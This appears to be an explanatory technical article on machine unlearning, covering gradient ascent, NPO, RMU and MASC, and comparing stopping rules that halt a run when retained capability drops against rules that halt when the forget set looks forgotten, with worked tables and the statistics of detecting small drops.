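# Early stopping on a drop in retained capability during machine unlearning

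## What is unlearning, and why can it damage the rest of a model?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen content and keeps everything else. The content might be one person's records, a copyrighted novel, or knowledge useful for making a pathogen. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and most of the early work responded to privacy law, particularly the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. More recent work applies unlearning to large language models, often for safety reasons.

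A neural network uses the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for many abilities, so an update that weakens the model's knowledge of one fact can also weaken its knowledge of others. One safeguard is to test the model's other abilities during unlearning and stop once the scores have dropped by a set amount.

The *forget set* is the examples or facts that the model should lose. The *retain set* is data representing what it should keep, which developers use to preserve the model's other abilities during training or to check them. To delete someone's data, developers normally use all the remaining training data as the retain set. To remove dangerous knowledge, they tend to use a rough stand-in for what the model should keep. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used Wikitext, a body of Wikipedia articles, because its unlearning method worked better when the retain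 data did not resemble the forget set, so that training on it could not restore the unwanted material.

### Two goals under one name

The older goal is to match a model that never saw the forget set. Retraining from scratch on everything else would produce exactly such a model, and this retrained model is the reference against which researchers judge cheaper methods. Retraining a large model for every deletion request costs far too much, so the cheaper methods edit the existing weights. A common formal definition requires, for any set $R$ of possible resulting weights,

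$$\Pr[\text{retrained}\in R]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{unlearned}\in R]+\delta,$$

and the same with the two models swapped. The probabilities are there because training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the examples), so retraining twice gives two slightly different models. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at zero, nobody could tell an unlearned model from a retrained one.

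This goal does not require the model to fail on the forget set. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a dataset of shapes that has many circles and few stars. A model retrained without two of the circles and one star still gets those two circles right, because it can learn from the many circles that remain, but it gets the star wrong. Retraining removes only the extra knowledge that came from those particular examples.

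The other goal is to remove a whole body of knowledge or a behaviour, whichever training examples it came from. The forget set is then only a sample, and the removal has to generalise beyond it. The reference is now a model that never trained on *any* example of the topic, which is hard to define because nobody has a complete list of such examples. Li and colleagues pursued this goal in biosecurity and cybersecurity. They built a test of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics and kept those questions out of the unlearning data, to see whether forgetting a set of related papers and code would carry over to the questions.

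Researchers disagree about what "unlearning" should mean. Triantafillou and colleagues want to keep the word for removing a topic or behaviour and to call the deletion of specific examples "untraining". *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that language-model research overuses the term, proposes roughly the reverse. The distinction matters because the two goals can require different results. A model that does worse on the forget set than a model retrained without that data has missed the retraining goal, but it may have fully met the removal goal. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) rates privacy as the most workable use of unlearning, because the data to remove are specific and identifiable.

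### Gradient ascent has no floor

Training a language model lowers its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). *Gradient ascent* runs this backwards on the forget set. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_F$ for the average over the forget set. Gradient ascent then minimises

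$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

which is the same as raising the ordinary loss as far as it will go.

When unlearning works by raising the model's loss on an answer, the loss can rise without limit, and nothing in the objective marks the point at which the answer has been forgotten. A model that gives the right answer one time in a thousand has forgotten it for most practical purposes, and its loss on that answer is about 6.9. Further training can push the loss to 13.8, which is one time in a million, or 20.7, which is one in a billion.

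Worse, the push gets stronger as the model unlearns. Each token has a raw score, its logit, which the model converts into a probability $p$. Ascent pushes down on the logit of the correct token with strength $1-p$. The push is 0.1 when the model is 90% sure of the token, then rises close to 1 and stays there once the token's probability is near zero. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proves, for a simple classifier under fairly restrictive assumptions, that the weights drift away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps.

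The drift affects other content in several ways. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that ascent can shrink a token's probability by lowering that token's logit or by raising the logits of other tokens, and the loss is the same either way. Unlearning some content also degrades similar content. In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) ran gradient ascent on a translation model with 220 million parameters. Examples unlike the rest of the training data took more steps to unlearn, but unlearning them barely reduced translation quality. Unlearning ordinary sentence pairs reduced quality rapidly. The model also forgot training sentences that resembled the unlearned ones, while similar sentences from outside the training data were hardly affected.

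Zhang and colleagues call the end state catastrophic collapse. They used TOFU, a benchmark of question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. A model first learns about all the authors and then has to forget some of them. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, ascent came closest to the retrained model at the sixth step, and after that the match became much worse. In a run on 5% of the authors, general performance dropped quickly to zero and the model produced gibberish. So ascent needs early stopping in practice, but they found that the right time to stop varied from case to case with no discernible pattern.

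### Gradient difference, NPO and RMU

The obvious repair is to keep training on the retain set at the same time. *Gradient difference* combines ascent on the forget set with weighted descent on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over the retain set, and a larger $\lambda$ preserves the other abilities more strongly. The retain term helps and can never fall below zero, but the total loss still has no lower bound because the forget term can go to minus infinity.

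A variant replaces the retain term with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the changed model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that ascent with this penalty still broke Phi-1.5, a small language model, when used to remove 5% of the TOFU authors. The paper's score for how much of the text a model still holds fell from 0.56 to 0.0000 on the forget set, and from 0.44 to 0.0000 on the data the model should have kept.

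*Negative preference optimization* (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, changes the forget loss itself. It compares the model's current probability for the unwanted answer with the original model's probability, $\pi_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

As the unwanted answer becomes unlikely the ratio goes to zero and so does the loss, which therefore has a floor. The gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by a weight,

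$$W=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_0^{\beta}}.$$

At the start the two probabilities are equal and $W=1$, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent. With $\beta=1$, $W$ falls to about 0.18 when the answer is ten times less likely than it was, and to about 0.02 when it is a hundred times less likely. The update from each example therefore weakens as its answer becomes less likely. A small $\beta$ removes most of this weakening, and in the limit $\beta\to 0$ NPO becomes gradient ascent.

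In the same simplified setting where ascent drifts in proportion to the number of steps, NPO still drifts, but much more slowly, with the logarithm of that number. In Wang and colleagues' runs on Phi-1.5, again with 5% of the authors to forget and a KL penalty in place, NPO cut the score on the kept data from 0.44 to 0.09. NPO also still needs the retain term. Zhang and colleagues were surprised to find that raising the term's weight from 0 to 2 brought NPO closer to the retrained model on the forget set as well. They guess that the term preserves the form of an answer while the model loses the facts. Raising the weight beyond 2 made forgetting worse.

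*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) leaves the output probabilities alone and works on the activations, the internal numbers that a model computes on the way to its answer. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the activations at one chosen layer and $h_0(x)$ those of the original model. RMU minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{F}\,\big\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\big\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\,\big\|h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\big\|^2,$$

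where $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are numbers that the developer picks. Text from the forget set ends up as noise inside the model, and text from the retain set should look the way it did before. A squared distance cannot go below zero, so RMU has a floor too. Wang and colleagues nevertheless found it very sensitive to the choice of layer and of $c$, with damage to other content about as large as the forgetting it bought.

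Li and colleagues describe a closely related method, CUT, which steers the activations towards those of a "novice" instead of a random vector. On Zephyr-7B, an open language model, CUT lowered accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Within MMLU, however, scores on virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forgotten material, fell much more.

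### What a low score on the forget set can mean

A model that scores 25% on a four-choice test of the material it was supposed to forget is performing at chance level, which could have three explanations. The model may have lost the knowledge. It may still contain the knowledge but no longer produce it when asked in that way, which requires separate tests to check. Or it may be so damaged that it would score 25% on any four-choice test.

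*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) traces the ambiguity of forget scores to the loss functions, which specify what should become less likely but not what the model should do instead. The probability of the unwanted text can move to a few other answers, spread thinly over many, or fall because the model has become worse at predicting text in general. The forget score is the same in all three cases. Wang and colleagues' score of 0.0000 on the forget set is therefore not enough to show perfect unlearning, especially since the other score reported beside it is also 0.0000.

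*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) compared fourteen unlearning methods on three sizes of Llama 3, or 42 combinations. It measured the margin by which each model still scored the correct answer token above the best alternative. In 41 combinations, this margin stayed above that of a model trained only on the retain set. The exception, gradient difference on the largest model, would rank as the most thorough unlearning by margin alone, but the model's general performance had collapsed.

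Unlearning can also damage a model without making it forget much. One of the older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B lowered biosecurity accuracy by only six points, to 59.5%, while the model's conversation score fell from 7.33 to 1.00. Scores on other tasks reveal this kind of damage, but they can't show whether the targeted knowledge was lost or only hidden.

### When ascent works at all

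A stricter check is to retrain many models without the forget set and compare the unlearned models with them. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, did this with image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain hundreds of times. They trained a ResNet-9 network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and chose nine forget sets of 10 to 500 images, some random and others made up of images with an especially strong influence on the model's predictions. They tried 35 combinations of learning rate (the size of each step) and running time for gradient ascent, and 48 settings for ascent combined with descent on the retain set. For each setting, they trained 100 models and measured how far these models' predictions differed from those of 100 retrained models, on the forget set and on other images.

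Most settings either broke the model or barely changed it. On a set of the most influential images, no run showed any sign of unlearning. On random images, some ascent runs got closer to the retrained models on the forget set but did significant damage elsewhere. The best results were on a different set, where some of the runs that included descent succeeded without breaking the model. They used about a quarter as much compute as full retraining to remove 0.2% of the data.

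A few plain ascent runs did appear to work when there were only 10 random images to forget. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this an illusion, because getting such a result in practice requires choosing the right learning rate and knowing when to stop. They could identify the good runs only by comparing them with retrained models, and anyone who has a retrained model doesn't need to unlearn. The model also unlearns different images at different speeds, so one stopping point may not suit a whole forget set.

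They also argue that pushing the score down is a mistake when the forget set is random, because a retrained model should do about as well on those images as on any others it has not seen. By their bound, with 500 random images the chance of a gap of ten percentage points or more is under one in ten thousand. This counts against using ascent to match a retrained model. The objection is weaker when the goal is to remove hazardous knowledge, since a low score is intended, but damage to the rest of the model matters just as much.

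Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also show mathematically that ascent can fail no matter when it is stopped. In one example, a model has a single weight, and every example, kept or forgotten, pushes that weight the same way. Retraining without the forget set gives back exactly the original weight, because the remaining examples still support it, but ascent combined with descent drives the weight to zero. In related cases, the retrained model lies on one side of the original and the ascent solution on the other, so even the first step moves away from the retrained model. They acknowledge that these are toy models, and some of their real networks did improve for a while before they broke. But where the forget set and the retain set overlap this closely, the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) is the one from before unlearning began.

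## How does the stopping rule work, and why does it watch the retained tasks?

The retained-capability stop is a loop that a developer puts around an unlearning method. It works with gradient ascent, NPO, RMU or anything else that changes the weights step by step. Before unlearning starts, the developer scores the original model on the retained tasks and picks a margin, the largest fall in that score they will accept. Then they:

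1. Run the unlearning method for a set number of steps.
2. Save a checkpoint and score it on the retained tasks.
3. Go back to step 1 if the score is still inside the margin.
4. Otherwise halt, and return the last checkpoint that was inside.

Write $R_0$ for the original model's retained score, $R_k$ for the score at checkpoint $k$, and $m$ for the margin. The loop halts at the first checkpoint where

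$$R_0-R_k>m$$

and returns checkpoint $k-1$. If the retained measure is a loss, where higher is worse, the two scores swap places. The loop also needs a cap on the number of steps, because some methods never do enough damage to cross the margin.

Here is an invented run with a margin of one point. Both scores are percentages, and the forget questions have four choices, so random guessing would score about 25%.

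| Checkpoint | Forget score | Retained score | Fall from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original model) | 62 | 64.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 55 | 63.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 46 | 63.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 38 | 63.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 27 | 61.0 | 3.0 |

The rule halts at checkpoint 5 and returns checkpoint 4, where forgetting is incomplete. The original model scored 37 points above guessing on the forget questions and checkpoint 4 still scores 13 points above, so about a third of the measurable knowledge is left. Checkpoint 5 has almost none left, but the rule discards it because it is designed to limit damage and doesn't use the forget score.

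Checking more often would not have helped much. If both scores had fallen linearly between checkpoints 4 and 5, the retained score would have reached 63.0 about a tenth of the way along, with the forget score still near 37. Going back to a saved checkpoint matters more, because a rule that halted and kept the current weights would have returned checkpoint 5, with three times the damage the developer had agreed to.

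### Why the retained tasks?

The stopping rule uses the retained score instead of the forget score mainly because the developer knows what the retained score should be, which is the original model's score, measured at the start. The developer often doesn't know what the forget score should be. For example, if the goal is to match retraining, the right forget score is that of a retrained model, which nobody has trained.

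Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, ran into this problem on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. In some of their runs on Llama 2, the unlearned model became more similar to the retrained one, then less similar as unlearning continued. They could see the turning point only because TOFU comes with a retrained model, and they leave to future work how to choose a stopping point without a retrained model.

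The retained tasks also need to be separate from the retain data that the method trains on. *Go Beyond Your Means* (Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues, 2025) compared unlearning methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using 10,000 retain images. When one method, DUCK, was used to forget 5,000 random images, accuracy on the retain images rose from 79% to almost 100%, while accuracy on the test set fell from 69.8% to 61.9%. A stopping rule that checked only the retain images would not have triggered.

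### Four uses of one margin

Papers use a limit on retained damage for four easily confused purposes. One is to halt a run, as the loop above does. Halting protects the model from further damage and saves the compute that the rest of the run would have used.

A developer can choose the strength of unlearning without halting a run. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) describes a method that goes through the forget set once, adds up the weight changes and applies them in a single update. A developer can save that update, apply it at several strengths, and keep the strongest version that stays within the margin. The same logic works for choosing a learning rate or the weight on a retain term.

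Sondej and colleagues use their limit mainly to compare methods at equal damage. Every method gets up to 10 epochs (passes through the forget set). Training stops once the KL divergence from the original model exceeds 0.01 on 128 held-out WikiText passages, and the last checkpoint within that budget is used in the comparison. They call the budget "a disruption ceiling all methods eventually cross, not an early stop". Their reason is that KL rises almost steadily during unlearning and is less noisy than the loss, so one unlucky reading should not put a method at a disadvantage.

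Training still halts and the experimenters keep an earlier checkpoint, as before, but they can now compare how much forgetting each method achieves for the same amount of damage. This comparison depends on every method reaching the ceiling. A method that levels off at a KL of 0.004 would enter the comparison with less damage than the others, and might look weak for that reason alone.

Comparisons without a common limit are harder to interpret. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report WikiText loss as a ratio to the original model's, and this ratio varies widely across the methods in their main comparison. Plain RMU reduced accuracy on cybersecurity questions to 28.7%, and RMU with a filter on its weight updates reduced it to 28.0%. These forget scores are similar, but plain RMU raised WikiText loss by 20.7%, while the filtered version raised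 it by 0.6%. This is less of a problem for the paper's conclusion than for a reader comparing forget scores alone, because the comparisons that matter most to its argument, which add its new loss to an already filtered method, have almost the same WikiText loss.

The remaining use is a pass/fail test on a finished model. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, reject an unlearned model if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, has risen by more than 10%. If the model fails, there is no earlier checkpoint to return to.

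### Margins in different units

A developer might let accuracy fall by at most 5%, WikiText loss reach 100.1% or 103% of its starting value, KL reach 0.01, or perplexity rise by at most 10%. Some of these limits are far stricter than others, even though they look similar.

Three of them are limits on the loss in different forms, so they convert exactly. Loss comes in nats per token, where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss. Take a model that starts at 2.00 nats per token, which is a perplexity of about 7.4:

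| Margin | Allowed rise in loss (nats per token) | As a share of the loss | As a rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at 100.1% of its start | 0.002 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Loss at 103% of its start | 0.060 | 3% | 6.2% |
| Perplexity up 10% | 0.095 | 4.8% | 10% |

The 10% perplexity margin therefore allows nearly 50 times as much damage as the 100.1% loss margin. How the two kinds of margin compare also depends on the model's starting loss. At a starting loss of 3.00, the 103% loss margin allows a rise of 0.09 nats instead of 0.06, while a 10% rise in perplexity is still 0.095 nats.

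KL doesn't convert, because it averages over different tokens. At each position in a text, let $\pi_0$ and $\pi_\theta$ be the probabilities that the original and the changed model give to a token. Then

$$\text{rise in loss}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_0}{\pi_\theta}\right],\qquad \text{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\log\frac{\pi_0}{\pi_\theta}\right].$$

The rise in loss averages over the tokens that actually come next in the text, while KL averages over possible next tokens, weighted by the probabilities the original model gave them. The two agree only if those probabilities were accurate.

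Suppose the original model gives two possible next tokens 50% each, and unlearning shifts this to 57% and 43%. The KL is 0.01 nats. The loss falls by 0.01 nats if the first token actually comes next 57% of the time, rises by 0.01 if it comes next half the time, and rises by 0.03 if it comes next 43% of the time. A KL budget therefore limits all change, including improvement. By Pinsker's inequality, an average KL of 0.01 per token means that no more than about 7 percentage points of probability have moved between tokens at each position, on average.

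Accuracy doesn't convert either, and "5%" is ambiguous because it could mean five percentage points or a twentieth of the starting score. The choice would decide the outcome in a case from Cha and colleagues, who used gradient ascent to remove 32 passages from the 125-million-parameter version of GPT-Neo, an open language model. Average accuracy on nine classification tasks fell from 43.4% to 39.9%, a drop of less than five points but more than a twentieth. Meanwhile, perplexity on the Pile, the collection of text that GPT-Neo was trained on, rose from 17.8 to 577.8. To get a classification question right, a model only has to rank the correct option above the others, and it can still do that quite often when its ability to write text is badly damaged.

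The choice of tasks can matter as much as the size of the margin. Yin and colleagues also ran MMLU on the models in their comparison of fourteen unlearning methods. On the smallest Llama model, a method called PDU lowered the MMLU score from 48.0% to 46.3%. The same model scored 0.000 on TOFU's own measure of general performance, which covers the remaining invented authors, real authors and world facts. That measure may exaggerate the damage, because it is a harmonic mean of nine scores and a single score near zero makes the whole figure low. Still, a stopping rule with a two-point margin on MMLU would not have been triggered by this model.

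### Stopping when the forget set looks forgotten

The alternative is to halt when the forget score reaches a target. Cha and colleagues used a version of this rule from Jang and colleagues (2023). After each epoch, they took two measurements on the forget set. *Extraction likelihood* measures how much the model's output overlaps with the real passage, here in runs of ten tokens. *Memorization accuracy* is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly. Unlearning counts as successful once both fall below their values on text the model has never seen.

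This is a sensible target, since a model retrained without the forget set would also treat those passages as unseen text. But it doesn't measure anything else about the model. The GPT-Neo model with a perplexity of 577.8 had reached the target. The same model also reached it after unlearning with Cha and colleagues' own loss function, which is bounded below, and its perplexity rose only from 17.8 to 18.1.

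Shamsian and colleagues used a similar rule in speech recognition. They wanted Whisper-Tiny, a small model that turns speech into text, to lose the ability to transcribe one particular speaker. They stopped when the word error rate on that speaker's recordings, which is the percentage of words that the model gets wrong, reached 75%. This gave them a comparison at equal forgetting, the mirror image of Sondej and colleagues' comparison at equal damage: bring every method to the same forget score, then see what is left of the rest. The error rate on other speakers had started at 11.1%. These are the averages over five runs, each forgetting a different speaker:

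| Method | Error on the forget recordings | Error on other speakers |
|---|---|---|
| OrthoGrad (Shamsian and colleagues' method) | 96.2% | 14.0% |
| GDR-GMA | 93.3% | 32.5% |
| NegGrad+ | 77.1% | 85.9% |
| SCRUB | 100% | 100% |

The table also shows that these runs overshot the 75% target, with three of the four methods ending above 93%. Shamsian and colleagues explain that the error rate tends to jump late in the run and cross any reasonable threshold within a single step. They conclude that the exact threshold matters little, which is fair for forgetting. But a forget-side rule returns the first checkpoint past its target, so when scores jump, it keeps the jump and any damage that came with it. A retained-capability stop instead returns the last checkpoint before its limit.

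The retained-capability stop has the opposite weakness, because a method that does nothing will pass it. In the ImageNet experiment with 5,000 random images, SCRUB lowered test accuracy only from 69.8% to 69.5%, and accuracy on the forget images only from 79.0% to 78.9%. That model would pass with almost any margin on test accuracy, even though it has unlearned almost nothing.

### MASC: a stop built into the loss

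Di Gennaro and colleagues have the most developed stopping rule based on forgetting. They object that developers normally train for a fixed time, save many checkpoints and then have to evaluate them all. Their method, MASC, uses the same quantity to train the model and to decide when to stop.

At each position in a forgotten text, MASC compares the logit of the true next token, $z_y$, with the logits of the $k$ most likely alternatives, which form a set $S_k$:

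$$g=z_y-\log\sum_{v\in S_k}e^{z_v}.$$

The MASC paper calls $g$ a margin, but "token margin" is clearer because $g$ is unrelated to the margin on the retained tasks. It measures how strongly the model still prefers the true token to its closest rivals. Taking $1/(1+e^{-g})$ gives the true token's share of the total probability of that token and its $k$ rivals. MASC treats a token as suppressed once this share is at or below a threshold $\rho$. On TOFU the threshold is 0.7, which corresponds to a token margin of about 0.85. MASC stops pushing tokens that are well below the threshold, whereas gradient ascent goes wrong by continuing to push them.

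To decide when to stop, MASC draws 8 to 16 examples from the forget set, leaving out those in the current training batch. It computes the fraction of tokens in each example that are not yet suppressed and averages these fractions. Training ends the first time the average is at or below a tolerance $\alpha$. On TOFU, $\alpha$ is 0.475, so almost half of the tokens can still be unsuppressed when training ends.

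That sounds lax, but reproducing a passage word for word requires getting every token right, and the probabilities multiply. If at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the $T$ tokens in a passage $y$ are suppressed, then each of those has probability at most $\rho$ and each of the others has probability at most 1. The probability of generating the whole passage after its prompt $x$ is therefore

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\le\rho^{\lceil(1-\alpha)T\rceil}.$$

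With the TOFU settings, a 20-token answer has at least 11 suppressed tokens, so the bound is $0.7^{11}$, or about 2%. For a 200-token passage, the bound is below one in a quadrillion.

The guarantee applies only to a passage that meets the condition, but the stopping rule checks only an average over a few passages. The average can be 0.475 even if no token is suppressed in one of the passages, and the bound does not apply to that passage. The guarantee also covers only exact reproduction. A model could give the same fact in other words, and Di Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not control this.

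The rule is also sensitive to $k$, the number of rival tokens. Raising $k$ from 10 to 1,000 made training stop after 74 steps instead of 82, and lowered a score for how much the model's answers differed from the forgotten ones from 0.70 to 0.37. Summing over more rivals makes the true token look less dominant even if its own logit has barely changed.

MASC is fast. It took 88 seconds on TOFU, with no checkpoint evaluations during the run, while the other methods took between 305 and 983 seconds. Its effect on retained knowledge varied widely. On TOFU, general performance rose slightly, from 0.628 to 0.666. The retained-knowledge score fell from 69.1 to 65.3 on a benchmark built from the Harry Potter books, and from 54.9 to 23.1 on one built from BBC news articles, where a retrained model scored 55.3. The news score was the lowest of any method that hadn't collapsed to zero, though Di Gennaro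 and colleagues describe it as "sometimes slightly lower" than that of other methods. MASC includes a KL penalty on the retain set, which discourages damage but doesn't limit it. Checking retained knowledge during the run would have caught the drop on the news benchmark with almost any margin.

A developer also can't simply attach MASC's stopping rule to another method. When Di Gennaro and colleagues tracked the same statistic under gradient difference and SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO), it stayed close to its starting value, so the rule would not have stopped either of them. The retained-capability stop is easier to use with other methods because it doesn't depend on how the method makes the model forget.

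### When stopping earlier doesn't help

Both kinds of rule assume that there is a good checkpoint somewhere in the run. Yin and colleagues tested this assumption for Margin Calibration, a short round of extra training for models already unlearned by other methods. It lowers the model's preference for the forgotten answers toward the level of a model trained only on the retain set, while a KL penalty on unrelated instructions is meant to protect everything else. The extra training removes more of the targeted knowledge but hurts general performance. This could be because it runs for too long.

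So they tried five ways of stopping the training earlier. On five unlearned versions of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, they cut the training from 80 steps to 40 or 20. In other runs, they stopped once the model's preference for the forgotten answers had fallen a set distance below the reference model's, and they tried three distances.

Stopping early lowered general performance for two of the five models. The model unlearned with gradient difference scored 0.109, which is poor, after the full 80 steps and 0.000 after each of the five early stops. The model unlearned with SimNPO scored 0.179 after the full run and between 0.002 and 0.079 after the shorter ones. For the other three models, the best early stop raised the score by 0.02 to 0.05.

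A KL penalty four times as strong did help the gradient-difference model, doubling its score to 0.221. Yin and colleagues conclude that the damage to this model comes from pushing on the wrong tokens, including ones that ordinary text needs, rather than from pushing for too long. The numbers fit this reading, since most of the harm seems to happen within the first 20 steps and later training repairs a little of it.

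A retained-capability stop would have handled that run safely by returning the model as it was before the extra training. It could not have found a better checkpoint if the run never produced one. If the rule keeps returning the first checkpoint or something close to it, the developer should change the method, because a wider margin would only allow more damage. Yin and colleagues also say that their own early stop, which checks how far forgetting has gone, is only half of what they need. They leave a rule that also checks capability and privacy to future work.

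### Asking for everything at once

Gulati and Wunder combine the two sides in a test on finished models. They fine-tuned small language models on 1,000 records and unlearned 200 of them. For comparison, they retrained from the same starting point on the other 800. An unlearned model has to pass four checks.

The membership check tests whether the forgotten records still look like training data. It uses the model's loss on a record to guess whether the model trained on it. The score is the AUC, the probability that the test rates a random forgotten record as more likely to be training data than a random unseen one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and the unlearned model must score between 0.45 and 0.55.

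The targeted-shift check asks whether the change fell on the right records. Let $L(P)$ be a model's average loss on a set of records $P$, and let $F$ be the forget set. The shift is

$$\text{shift}(P)=\frac{L_{\text{unlearned}}(P)-L_{\text{before}}(P)}{L_{\text{retrained}}(F)-L_{\text{before}}(F)}.$$

A shift of 1 on the forget set means unlearning raised the loss by the same amount as retraining did. Gulati and Wunder require a shift of at least 0.5 on the forget set and between -0.2 and 0.2 on the retained records.

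The utility check is the 10% limit on perplexity, which applies separately to the retained records and to held-out text. Finally, the run must be numerically sound, with no infinite losses and no batch loss above 20.

Two of these checks limit the damage to retained records, and which one is stricter depends on the data. If retraining raises the forget loss by 0.3 nats, the shift check allows the retained loss to move by 0.06 nats, less than the 0.095 the perplexity limit allows. If retraining raises the forget loss by 1 nat, the shift check allows 0.2, so the perplexity limit is stricter.

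On a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama and a set of scientific abstracts, no tested setting of gradient ascent with descent on the retain set, NPO with retain training, or SCRUB passed all four checks. The retrained models passed every time. For gradient ascent with descent, weak settings changed the forget set too little and strong ones damaged the model. In one sweep of seven strengths, four gave an average membership score in the range that counts as forgotten. All four also raised perplexity on the retained records, by a factor of 13 in the mildest case and about 49 million in the worst. A developer who stopped on the membership score alone would have shipped one of these models.

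Gulati and Wunder also require a single model to pass every check. An average over several models can meet limits that none of them meets individually. At one setting, the averages over three training runs met both the shift and utility limits, but only one of the three models met both, and none passed the membership check.

The evidence covers only two small model families and a light form of fine-tuning, and the thresholds are engineering choices, so the results don't show that these methods can never pass. The broader lesson about forget-side measures is better supported, because Gulati and Wunder ran the membership test on the retrained models first. On the abstracts it gave 0.47, as it should. On a set of book excerpts it gave 0.12 for the first model family and 0.26 for the second, so it would have failed models that had never been fine-tuned on those records. This was probably because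 the "unseen" excerpts came from different books. When they used unused excerpts from the same pool instead, the second family's score rose to 0.52.

This kind of check requires retraining at least a few models, which takes a lot of compute. Gulati and Wunder answer that a developer only has to do this once, to find out whether the test works, and can then use the test on later deletion requests.

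## How large a drop should be allowed, and can tests detect it?

A one-point margin only works if the test can tell a one-point drop from chance. The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all the questions its makers could have asked, and the same model would score slightly differently on another sample. The typical size of this variation is the standard error. For a model with accuracy $a$ on $N$ questions, it is

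$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{N}}.$$

At 65% accuracy, the standard error of a score is about 0.4 points on MMLU, which has roughly 14,000 questions, and 2.1 points on a test with 500. The stopping rule uses the difference between two scores. If the two models answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.6 points with 14,000 questions each and 3.0 points with 500, so a developer who enforced a one-point margin that way with 500 questions would mostly be measuring chance variation.

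### Asking both models the same questions

Scoring both models on the same questions removes much of this noise. A question that both models get right, or both get wrong, adds nothing to the difference. Only the flips count. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the original model gets right, and $c$ the number that only the unlearned model gets right. Then

$$\text{drop}=\frac{b-c}{N},\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\sqrt{\frac{p}{N}},\qquad p=\frac{b+c}{N}.$$

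Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, derive this for models that developers have compressed by storing numbers less precisely, but the statistics are the same for unlearning. The formula is exact when there is no true drop and close when the drop is small. If 10% of the answers flip, pairing the questions cuts the error by slightly more than half:

| In percentage points | 500 questions | 14,000 questions |
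|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one score at 65% | 2.1 | 0.40 |
| Standard error of the difference, separate questions | 3.0 | 0.57 |
| Standard error of the difference, same questions | 1.4 | 0.27 |
| Smallest measured drop that is significant at the 5% level | 2.3 | 0.44 |
| True drop that the test detects 80% of the time | 3.5 | 0.66 |

The significance test is a one-sided McNemar's test. If unlearning did no harm, each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. Suppose 50 of 500 answers flip, with 30 losses and 20 gains. Accuracy falls by two points, but chance alone would produce at least 30 losses in 50 flips about 10% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of damage.

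Kübler and colleagues tried the test on Llama 3.1 8B with 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. Harmless rounding errors flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers when they reran the same model or moved it to different hardware or software, and shifted the score on one benchmark by half a point. The test easily detected a 0.79-point drop in overall accuracy caused by one form of compression. It also detected a 0.29-point drop on a 70-billion-parameter model. A fixed two-point threshold would have missed both drops.

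Kübler and colleagues conclude that fixed accuracy thresholds can't be robust across models and datasets. That is right for detecting whether a model got worse at all, but a developer who sets a margin has already accepted some damage and wants to limit it. Still, if the margin is smaller than the test's noise, the developer can't reliably tell whether the drop has exceeded it.

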